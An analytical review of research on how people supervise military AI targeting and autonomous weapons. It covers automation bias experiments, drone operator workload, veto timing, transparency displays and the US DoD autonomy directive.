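The advice was often right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the drop to 16% could reflect either better judgement or more stubbornness. One result suggests better judgement, at least among people who had done badly during practice. Of the changes they made between right and wrong answers, the share that went from wrong to right rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

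In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Anyone who switched to a wrong answer in those rounds had ignored available evidence, which fits the definition of automation bias.

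The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%, and the public did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0%. Those totals include trials in which the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates that the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The public's rate is a little more than twice the cadets' on either measure, but the percentages for all trials understate by about half how often each group accepts wrong advice.

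It isn't clear that military training caused the gap. The cadets were better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice. The public identified 52%, about the rate expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The surveys were also three years apart, since the public took the test in 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. But deciding whether to trust an algorithm might, and young people had had much more contact with AI by 2025. Civilian students tested in 2025 would have made a better comparison.

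The study also reports that the two groups rejected right advice at about the same rate, in 229 of 516 trials for the cadets (44.4%) and 718 of 1,592 for the public (45.1%). These figures are a poor measure of algorithm aversion because the researchers counted every failure to change an answer after right advice as a rejection. If about half the advice was right, the cadets "rejected" nearly nine-tenths of the right advice. That is plausible only if the count includes cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

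People accept a machine's advice more often when they can't check it at all. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol from memory. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

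When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The average loss over all rounds was probably about half as large, because participants almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed.

Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was random and gave them no information. An officer who already believes that the truck is a launcher could gain the same unjustified confidence when software agrees.

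Participants could not find out that the advice was random. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but they never learned which answers were right. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been better at the task, deferring to it would often have been sensible. The experiment therefore measured how much people trust an untested machine when they have little other information. It had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might also have deferred to a confident stranger.

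Making the robot look human had only a small effect. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid gave a different answer and 65.1% when a machine displayed one in a text box. A plain targeting screen could presumably be almost as persuasive.

### Distrusting or ignoring the machine

Military personnel were cautious when they used a more realistic system. *Black Box Warfare* (Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a system that recreated the interface and functions of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when intelligence officers recommended them than when the system did. The difference was greatest when expected civilian harm was high.

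This study is the best evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the software recommends, because the sample was large, the participants served in a military that uses such systems, and the screen resembled the real one.

However, the experiments compared participants' trust in a machine with their trust in people, not with the machine's accuracy. Suppose participants had approved 70% of strikes on an officer's information and 60% on the system's. If only half the strikes were justified, they would have trusted both sources too much, and their greater doubts about the machine would have improved their decisions. To show that algorithm aversion leads to worse decisions, an experiment must also establish which recommendations were right.

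Participants' extra caution when potential civilian harm was high is ambiguous in the same way. More rejections are justified when a wrong approval would kill more people, so if participants applied that caution only to the machine, they may have been too lenient with the human officers.

Australian officer cadets neither followed the machine nor resisted it in an experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026). *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports the experiment, which tested whether labels on a video changed decisions to shoot. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes the design. Eighty-one cadets played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching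 with an object such as a rifle or a camera. They had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels in the style of object-recognition software. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight.

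The study could have missed small effects. The cadets made 972 decisions. If a third of the clips had wrong labels and a third had none, each of those groups contained about 324 decisions, too few to reliably detect a difference of two or three percentage points. A difference that small would matter in a war with thousands of such decisions.

The labels also named objects without recommending an action. A cadet who ignores the word "rifle" beside what is plainly a camera is correcting a classification, while an officer who rejects a recommended strike has to disagree with a conclusion that may rest on several sources.

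### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | What they could check | Effect of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | A partly hidden aircraft, seen for seconds | Changed their answers in 23% of rounds with advice from an AI or a person |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | The same, in easier rounds | Followed about 8% of wrong AI advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 members of the public | Their memory of a brief image | Reversed 58% to 67% of answers when contradicted |
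| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence on a replica targeting screen | Approved strikes less readily than on a human officer's information |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 officer cadets | Video of the person approaching | No detectable effect |

The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the groups by gullibility. But being able to check the machine's recommendation explains much of the pattern. The cadets with a video to watch ignored the labels, while people who had only a fading memory to rely on usually deferred to the machine.

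The same pattern appears within the experiments. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Those who had got all five practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got all five right. In the drone simulation, participants who kept their initial answer when the robot disagreed had an average starting confidence of about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who changed it.

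An officer reviewing a target list often has less to go on than the Australian cadets did. The officer may have only a still image with a box around the truck, or a score calculated from phone records, and can't watch the target long enough to form an independent opinion. That wrong labels didn't sway the cadets is little reassurance about these recommendations.

Expertise probably matters too, but the experiments didn't separate it from other differences. The military participants were often better at the task or had more to look at, and none of the studies gave soldiers and civilians the same task in the same year. The Israeli study compared two sources of information, while the drone simulation compared people's answers before and after advice, so the two studies could lead to opposite conclusions even about the same people.

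Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that a mistake could kill children, but participants still deferred to the robot in most disagreements. They were more reluctant to defer when they had first identified the image as civilian and the robot called it an enemy. If that reluctance carries over to real operations, officers would accept advice to spare a target more readily than advice to attack it. An experiment with the Israeli replica could test this by having the system recommend against some strikes.

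Time pressure might make people follow the machine because checking takes effort, or reject it because they can't check. The aircraft test gave people less time in rounds that also hid more of the aircraft, so it can't separate the effect of time from the effect of visibility. A useful experiment would show officers the same files, some containing known errors, for 20 seconds, three minutes and half an hour.

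### Months of routine use under orders

In the aircraft tests and the drone simulation, about half the advice was wrong. A headquarters would never adopt software that bad, or would soon stop using it. A reviewer who checks 20 recommendations an hour from software that is right 99% of the time sees a wrong one about every five hours. After weeks of this, the reviewer has approved thousands of good recommendations and has learned that looking closely almost never changes the decision.

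None of these experiments tested that situation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A laboratory test in which the machine makes frequent errors may therefore make reviewers look more alert than they would be in service.

Conversely, one publicised disaster might lead a whole headquarters to reject good recommendations for months, or to disconnect the software, as operators in Somalia did. A single session can't show how trust changes after months of successes and one terrible mistake.

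The participants also had no commander waiting for targets. Officers whose superiors complain about a short list may approve names they would reject in an experiment. Other officers might lean towards rejection, because they may fear prosecution for a wrong strike but hear nothing about a launcher that got away. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who set those procedures are at fault. Patriot crews in 2003 had been trained to trust their system, so individual psychology doesn't fully explain their obedience.

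The West Point experiment also couldn't test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert, because participants could revise their answers only after receiving advice. This form of automation bias is harder to study than accepting bad advice. A reviewer who works through 20 recommended targets an hour may never look at a nearby farmyard where a launcher the software missed is preparing to fire.

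Surveys can reach more senior people, but they record opinions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges on what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. These officers are closer than students to the people who approve real strikes, but an officer who describes a cautious policy in a survey may act differently at the end of a 12-hour shift.

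### Explanations and training

The Israeli study gives the most encouraging evidence that explanations help. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information removed the gap between strikes based on the system's information and those based on human officers'. The detail consisted of three pieces of source data, according to a reader's summary on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security post that reproduces the study's abstract. According to the abstract, such features promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

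More approvals don't necessarily mean better decisions, though. The reviewer described earlier rejects 6 wrong recommendations and 18 right ones. If explanations halved both numbers, wrong approvals would rise from 4 to 7, while wrong rejections would fall from 18 to 9. Accuracy would improve from 78% to 84%. But for a commander who thinks a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a missed target, the total harm would rise from 58 to 79 times the harm of one missed target.

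An explanation helps if it leads the reviewer to reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting many more right ones. Explanations did not have this effect in the experiment with the hidden hostile ship. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

For the truck, "launcher, 94%, matches known shapes" gives the officer almost nothing to check. The software would help more by showing that the image is from 9:40 this morning, that the radio intercept is from yesterday and could have come from anywhere within two kilometres, and that the database entry hasn't changed since 2016. The officer could then ask for a newer image or discount the intercept. The software should also show evidence against its recommendation, such as a second image in which the "launcher"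 looks like pipes.

The evidence for training is mostly indirect. The cadets' low rate of automation bias is consistent with good training, but also with greater skill and three more years of exposure to AI. The survey's rise from 20% to 25% suggests a risk that a short introduction to AI increases people's confidence in it before they learn where it fails. However, the survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show how a course would affect any one person.

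In another result from West Point, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, although the advice was just as likely to be wrong whichever description they read. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Real test results would be a good reason to trust a system more, but the cadets were responding to a statement about testing, which a manufacturer could also put in a brochure.

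Training would probably help more if reviewers practised on the system they will use, with errors planted among realistic recommendations and the right answers revealed afterwards. They could learn, for instance, that the software often mistakes irrigation pipes for launch tubes. Trainers could also measure how many wrong recommendations and how many right ones each reviewer rejects. A commander needs both numbers to judge whether the review is worthwhile. The exercises would need updating whenever the software changed.

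### Independent second checks

A more demanding remedy is to have an analyst assess the target without seeing the software's recommendation. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that the Israeli military describes its goal for Gospel as a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. If staff follow that procedure, a strike requires two separate conclusions that agree, not just an analyst's approval of the system's recommendation.

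Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But their own participants, like those in the aircraft tests, had already committed to an answer before receiving the machine's advice. Most of Holbrook's participants still reversed their answer when the robot disagreed.

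Having the analyst answer first is therefore not enough if they can quietly change their answer afterwards. A stronger rule would record the first answer and, if it differed from the software's recommendation, put the target on hold until someone found new evidence. The analyst could still change their mind, but would have to cite something other than the recommendation. This rule would do more to prevent wrong attacks than missed targets, since a launcher may escape while the staff investigate.

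The effect of adding a second reviewer is easy to calculate if the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose each reviewer rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones, and an attack needs approval from both.

| For 100 recommendations | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved | 4 | 1.6 |
| Right targets rejected | 18 | 32.4 |

The second reviewer prevents 2.4 wrong attacks but rejects 14.4 more right targets. The second review is worthwhile only if a wrong attack is more than six times as bad as a missed target, twice the ratio needed to justify the first reviewer. If a disagreement leads to another look instead of a final rejection, the required ratio stays the same, but it is easier to meet because each wrong rejection does less harm.

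The calculation fails if both reviewers use the same file, or if the software and the analyst both draw their "complete match" from one database. The same problem arises when several reports come from one source. A separate source, such as a new satellite image, would add more than a second reviewer's signature.

Independent checks also need time. With four reviewers, 80 recommendations an hour and two reviews per recommendation, each review can take at most 90 seconds. If a fresh assessment takes 20 minutes, the four reviewers can complete 12 an hour. A force that wants a fresh assessment of all 80 would need about 27 analysts, or would have to accept fewer targets.

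## Supervising systems that act on their own

A force that can't find 27 analysts may look for machines that need fewer decisions from people. Suppose it sends armed drones to search for rocket launchers by themselves while one officer watches several on a screen. Engineers call this *supervisory control*. The officer gives a computer a goal and some limits, the computer works toward the goal using its own sensors and motors, and the officer steps in if something goes wrong.

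Drones now do the aiming and steering that used to fill an operator's day. Before launch, an officer decides where each drone may search, what it may search for and for how long. During the flight, the officer watches and may redirect a drone or call it back. Afterwards, the officer reviews the recordings and adjusts the limits for the next flight.

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, describe drone control as three loops, using a model from Cummings and colleagues. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying steadily, the middle one steers it along a route and around threats, and the outermost determines what the mission requires, such as which building to watch. Keeping an aircraft stable by hand takes so much attention that one operator can handle several drones only if machines run the inner two loops.

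### Limits set before launch

The officer limits the system mainly by area, time and type of target. Suppose a drone may attack anything it recognises as a launcher, and it mistakes 0.2% of other vehicles for launchers. The area contains 300 other vehicles, and 200 more drive in each hour. The drone could examine 500 in an hour, so the officer should expect it to mistake about one for a launcher.

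If the officer cuts the area to a tenth and the time to 15 minutes, and traffic falls in proportion, the drone could examine only about 35 other vehicles. The expected number of wrong matches drops to 0.07 per flight, or about one in every 14 flights, even though the recognition software is no better. The drone is also much less likely to find a launcher, because the launcher may be outside the smaller area.

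A limit on the number of attacks reduces the harm when the officer's estimate of the traffic is badly wrong, for instance because a convoy of forty refugee trucks has taken the forest road. If the software mistakes one of the trucks for a launcher, it may well mistake the others for launchers too. A limit of one attack per flight doesn't make the first mistake less likely, but it prevents the software from attacking the other 39 trucks on that flight.

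The limits set at launch all depend on a forecast of what the area will contain. If a convoy appears, an officer with a working radio link can shrink the area. Without a link, the officer has to rely on the original limits. Whether that is lawful is a separate question from whether it reduces mistakes.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

On many Ukrainian attack drones, a person chooses the target and only the end of the flight is automated. A pilot watching live video flies the drone towards the target by radio. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because the drone has dropped behind a hill or come close to a jammer. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the picture is still clear. The software then looks for the same pattern in each new video frame and steers to keep that pattern in the centre until the drone hits the target.

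Once the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack, so in this respect the drone resembles an ordinary guided missile. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and a family could walk out of the farmhouse in that time.

The software can also lose the target. Porat and colleagues' simulator had a similar feature, which locked a surveillance camera on to a moving vehicle. In city scenes with look-alike vehicles and buildings that blocked the view, experienced operators with one drone kept the target locked only 31% of the time.

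Designers have to decide what an attack drone does after losing its lock on a target. If it turns away or flies into the ground, it attacks only what the pilot chose. If it looks for another vehicle of the same kind, the software is selecting targets, and the drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. A small software change could move the drone from one category to the other, and the pilot might not notice any difference in the controls.

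### How many vehicles one person can handle

A simple formula gives an upper limit. Let N be the time a vehicle can be left alone before it needs attention, and I the time each intervention takes. After dealing with the first vehicle, the operator has N seconds before it needs attention again. In that time the operator can deal with N / I others. Counting the first vehicle, the total is

N / I + 1.

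If each drone can be left alone for 120 seconds and each intervention takes 30 seconds, one operator can supervise 120 / 30 + 1 = 5 drones. The operator is then always busy, and no drone waits.

That works only if the drones need attention one at a time, at even intervals. If all five need attention at once, the last waits two minutes before the operator looks at it. If each problem must be solved within a minute, the operator can save only two of the five drones.

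Ordinary bad timing also causes delays. The table assumes that 120 and 30 seconds are averages and that the actual times vary randomly, as in basic queueing theory.

| Drones | Average wait for the operator | Share of time the operator is free |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 seconds | 62% |
| 3 | 14 seconds | 45% |
| 4 | 24 seconds | 31% |
| 5 | 37 seconds | 20% |

With five drones, each call waits 37 seconds on average, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. An employer who saw only the idle time might add a sixth drone. If the average wait should be no more than about 15 seconds, the operator can handle three drones.

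Switching between drones also takes time, because an operator who has been watching a shoreline has to remember what the drone over the farmyard was doing. If that takes 15 seconds, each intervention takes 45 seconds instead of 30, and the formula gives 3.7. The operator can therefore handle only three drones, even with perfect timing.

Better automation raises the number of drones one operator can supervise, mainly by increasing the time each drone can fly without attention. If that time were ten minutes, one operator could supervise 21 drones. But designers usually estimate it from normal flights, when the drones' problems are unrelated. An enemy who jams the whole area can make all 21 drones need help in the same minute.

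### Fifteen drones or three

Porat and colleagues found that one experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control the missions of only three.

In the test that produced the figure of 15 drones, five operators only checked whether each drone was working properly. At first they compared 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist, one drone at a time. Checking each drone took five minutes, and monitoring five drones exhausted the operators within an hour. The researchers then had the software mark abnormal readings and display all the drones together. The operators spotted most faults in about five seconds, and did as well with ten drones as with five. When the software showed each drone's condition as a single icon on a map, they could monitor 15 to 17 drones. The same five people tried every version, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

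Adding graphs of each reading over time helped operators find the cause of a fault in under five minutes in 95% of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. But the number of drones they managed fell to ten, because they spent more of their attention on finding causes.

Controlling missions was much harder. Ten experienced operators each used three drones to guard a building with several entrances, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended. The figure of three comes from a later test in which all the drones watched one building and the operator had extra tools, such as a command that moved the camera repeatedly through a list of points. The researchers compared these operators with teams of three people who each had one drone and no extra tools.

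| | One operator with tools | Team of three without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles leaving the building that they missed | 3% | 1% |
| Suspect vehicles that they missed | 0.5% | 0% |
| Vehicles reported more than once | 8% | 25% |
| Time to settle into the task | 3.5 minutes | 13 minutes |

The team saw more, but its members hindered one another. Repeated reports matter in targeting because they can be mistaken for independent confirmation. Single operators with four drones felt lost, and some ignored one of the pictures. Three drones is therefore close to the limit for trained operators with good tools and a compact task.

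The formula helps explain the gap between 15 and three. Software can monitor an engine and alert the operator, so the operator can leave a healthy drone alone for a long time. But an operator who has to watch video for a suspect who might appear at any moment can hardly leave the drone alone.

Trials of uncrewed wingmen, which fly alongside crewed aircraft, have involved similarly small numbers. In June 2025, one operator aboard an Australian E-7A radar aircraft took control of two Ghost Bat jets in flight and a third that existed only in simulation. An operator can direct far more machines in a swarm by giving orders to groups. In an American military research exercise in 2021, one person directed more than 100 small drones and ground robots in this way. These demonstrations show that one person can issue the orders, but they provide much less evidence about how many mistaken targets that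 person would notice, which matters more if the drones are armed.

### Leaving the pilot the trigger

Supervisors also have to divide their attention between the automated task and their other work. The psychologist P. A. Hancock tested this in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*. Twelve pilots flew a simulator in which they had to steer along a marked path, correct faulty lights and gauges, and hit ground targets with the right weapon.

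The pilots steered least accurately when they did everything by hand. They steered better when the computer found and identified the targets but left the firing to them, and best when the computer fired as well. But they responded faster to faulty lights and gauges when they fired themselves, averaging 3.28 seconds, than when the computer fired, averaging 3.81. Neither time differed reliably from that in the manual sessions.

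Hancock concludes that the results support leaving weapons release to the pilot. The measurements support this only weakly, since full automation gave better steering and the advantage of partial automation was about half a second on one task. Hancock acknowledges that nobody can say in general how much steering error half a second is worth.

A better argument for giving pilots control of the trigger is that they could stop the computer's errors before firing. The researchers had the computer make a mistake on the last target of each automated session. Under full automation, the pilots nearly always reported the mistake correctly afterwards, but by then the computer had released the weapon. The pilots were probably unusually vigilant, however, because each automated session lasted six minutes, a target appeared about once a minute, and they knew that the researchers would ask how many targets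 the computer had hit correctly.

### Missing the machine's mistakes

Monica Tatasciore, Vanessa Bowden, Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have studied what happens when automation fails late in a longer task. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), participants worked in a simulated submarine. They tracked surrounding contacts, classified them, marked where each would pass closest and dived when necessary. Some had no automation, some received recommended classifications, and some had a system that classified the contacts itself.

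Recommendations improved classification and reduced workload, but participants did worse on their other tasks. The system that acted by itself also reduced workload, without harming the other tasks or participants' awareness of the situation. When the automation began to classify contacts wrongly, participants whose system acted by itself were less likely to notice than those who had been receiving recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified less accurately than participants who had never had automation.

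When a system only makes recommendations, the operator has to handle each contact, even if only by pressing "accept", and might spot a mistake while doing so. A system that acts on its own removes that opportunity. On a submarine, a wrong label can mislead the crew in every later decision until somebody notices it.

The group found a different drawback in simulated air traffic control. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students one of two systems. One highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided whether to separate them. The other separated aircraft automatically. Each system missed 6 of 30 conflicts.

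Students with the fully automatic system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, though they eventually resolved about as many. That delay may be harmless when two airliners are several minutes apart, but it can last longer than the whole engagement when a missile is approaching a ship.

These results partly fit an earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It found that as automation does more, workload falls and routine performance improves, but people understand the situation less well and take over less successfully. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because higher trees fall harder. The submarine study is a partial exception, since awareness didn't decline, and in the air traffic study workload fell too little to rule out chance. It is still sensible to assume the pattern by default, and designers should have to show why their own system would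 be an exception.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how they felt. Students were less likely to catch a conflict the automation had missed when they were more tired or had a heavier workload than usual. They caught more of these conflicts when they trusted the automation more than usual, but in the group's previous study higher trust had made people slower. A commander can reasonably relieve a supervisor for fatigue, but a report of high trust could mean either that the supervisor understands the system or that they have stopped checking it.

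### Losing awareness and losing skill

Monitoring is hard partly because it gives people so little to do. A pilot steering a drone learns about the wind, the terrain and the state of the engine by steering. A supervisor has to collect the same information deliberately, and almost always finds that nothing needs doing. The supervisor then turns to other work, and when an alarm sounds, may need half a minute to work out where the drone is and what task it was carrying out.

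People supervising automated systems can lose awareness within minutes, and their manual skills fade over months. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The automatic flight system handed control to the crew soon after detecting faulty readings from an airspeed sensor, and the aircraft stalled. Investigators listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause.

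Automation usually hands control back to a person when its sensors disagree or the situation falls outside its program, so that person has to fly the hardest part of the flight with little recent practice. Bainbridge's irony is especially relevant here, because people get fewer chances to practise as the automation improves.

Aviation guidelines now advise pilots to fly by hand regularly. A drone force could give its operators similar practice by switching off automatic tracking in some exercises or feeding false positions into the display without warning. This takes training hours, which automation was partly supposed to save. It may also be harder than in aviation, because airline pilots learn to fly before they learn to supervise an autopilot, while a new drone operator may never have searched for or tracked a target by hand. That operator would first have to learn a skill that the job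 seldom uses.

### When a veto is too short to use

A person on the loop can in principle stop the machine before it acts. How useful this is depends on how much time they have compared with how much they need.

Suppose a ship's automatic gun detects an incoming object six kilometres away and must open fire by the time the object is two kilometres away. An object moving at 300 metres a second covers those four kilometres in about 13 seconds. If the system needs four seconds to track and label the object, the operator has about nine seconds left. If the object moves at 900 metres a second, the operator has less than half a second.

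Suppose the operator needs two seconds to notice the alert, three to read the display, five to check whether a friendly aircraft is due in that direction, and one to press the veto button, for a total of 11 seconds. The faster object leaves nine, so the operator can press the button in time only by skipping the check that would give a reason to press it.

ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in a 2026 policy paper that supervision by a person on the loop turns into rubber-stamping under such conditions. It cites the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado, and reports that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry put the time to decide at about a minute. The two figures may be measured from different starting points, but the difference matters because a crew with working communications could have asked another unit about the aircraft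 in a minute, but could have done little in ten seconds except trust the symbol.

The later loss of the American F/A-18 shows that extra human steps can fail even when there is time for them. After the Tornado was shot down, the Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until somebody deliberately made them ready. According to ARI, which draws on a later account by Hawley, an officer then ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation. The system was already set to engage the target, so it fired. The officer either didn't know the order would have this effect or forgot. A safeguard of this kind works only if the command that lets the system fire is the one the crew means as permission to fire.

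ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. It cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds. That research includes a laboratory study of drivers, who can see the road ahead, whereas an officer deciding whether a radar contact is hostile may need information that isn't on the screen.

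The proposal is also inconsistent with ARI's account of Patriot. If ten seconds was too short for the operator to exercise any control, a five-second minimum can't guarantee control. The exemption is probably unavoidable, but it excludes the guns and missiles with the shortest veto times. The minimum would then apply mostly to attacks on targets such as the truck, where five seconds is far too short because a drone could usually circle for another minute with little downside.

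A system can also wait for approval before it acts. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which operators of simulated vehicles did better with automation that needed their consent than with automation that acted unless they objected, or with manual control. Waiting for consent suits attacks on trucks better than the defence of a ship, because the ship could be sunk during the delay.

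When the crew cannot usefully veto the gun's action, it has to decide before the object appears. It can switch the gun to automatic only when an attack is likely, limit it to the direction the threat would come from, and switch it off before friendly aircraft return. These are the same limits of area, time and target type that the officer set for the drone. They let the crew make the difficult decision while it can still check the flight schedule.

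### Displays that show a system's reasoning

Designers often try to help supervisors by showing what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Researchers call this *transparency*. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on it, about half in military settings. The overall trend was favourable. Some studies found that people understood the situation better and performed better, others found no effect, and only two found a higher workload. Twelve of the experiments used non-expert participants, so the results may not carry over to trained crews.

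Experiments with licensed nuclear operators are closer to real supervision. Operators responded to faults faster when displays showed what the automation was doing to individual pieces of equipment. But when an automatic system ran the whole plant, separate displays of its activities had no clear benefit, and operators noticed fewer deviations from normal. The extra displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant itself. An officer supervising drones could make the same mistake by reading a list of each drone's planned actions and neglecting the video.

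*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, and made people depend more on the automation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that in some studies transparency brought no benefit, or made decisions worse because people agreed too readily with the automation.

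*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how accuracy and dependence can rise together. It pools six experiments in which people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, with advice from a recommender. Seeing the recommender's reasoning led people to accept more correct advice but not to reject more wrong advice, and it made them more likely to agree in general.

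Suppose 80 of a system's 100 recommendations are right. An operator who can't see the system's reasoning accepts 64 of those and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 74 correct decisions. With the reasoning displayed, the operator accepts 72 of the right ones and still rejects 10 of the wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 82%. That improvement is useful when choosing which drone should photograph a bridge. If each recommendation is an attack, however, displaying the reasoning leads to eight more correct attacks but prevents none of the ten mistaken ones.

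Showing the machine's confidence doesn't seem to be a substitute for showing its reasoning. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people used the automation more accurately when they saw its reasoning, but not when they saw how confident it was.

Tatasciore and colleagues also tried letting people choose when to see the reasoning, hoping those who asked for it would read it more carefully. Participants asked for it on only 41% of missions. They asked more often on missions they found difficult, but not on those where a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display.

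In these experiments, the screen often showed evidence that the advice was wrong. If the recommender had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the map showed a rain symbol but the graph of the recommender's reasoning did not, so participants had to compare the two to find the error. An officer supervising five armed drones would have to make that kind of comparison for one drone while the other four were still flying. Software could make some of these comparisons and hold the attack when the displays disagreed, giving the officer a specific discrepancy to resolve.

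## Rules on the human role and responsibility for errors

The law of war does not explicitly require a force to have an officer oversee those five drones. It makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but as CNN reports, it sets no explicit limits on where in the process a force may use AI. Most rules that describe the human role are national policies, and many rely on the word "appropriate".

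### American policy

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. According to the department's summary, anyone who authorises or operates these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon must also have worked reliably under realistic conditions.

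The directive doesn't specify which level of judgement is appropriate. For a ship's gun facing missiles, it may be enough for the captain to choose when to switch on automatic fire. For a drone circling a farmyard, an officer may have to approve the attack. This lets the Pentagon apply one policy to very different weapons, but also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a commander has breached the policy.

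Horowitz (2025), who worked on the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon, treats the common belief that it requires a human in the loop as a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* maintains that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Horowitz has the better reading, because the directive requires judgement over the use of force without naming the step at which a person must exercise it. American ships can switch their Phalanx guns to automatic, which would be impossible if every shot needed a person's approval.

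The directive also covers only weapons. Its definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Software that moves a truck to the top of a target list doesn't engage it, so the directive doesn't apply to that software, even if the officer who approves the attack never looks further down the list. The law of war and the Pentagon's general principles for AI still apply.

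A provision in a House defence bill would close part of this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the provision would require the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including in target development and weaponeering. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change".

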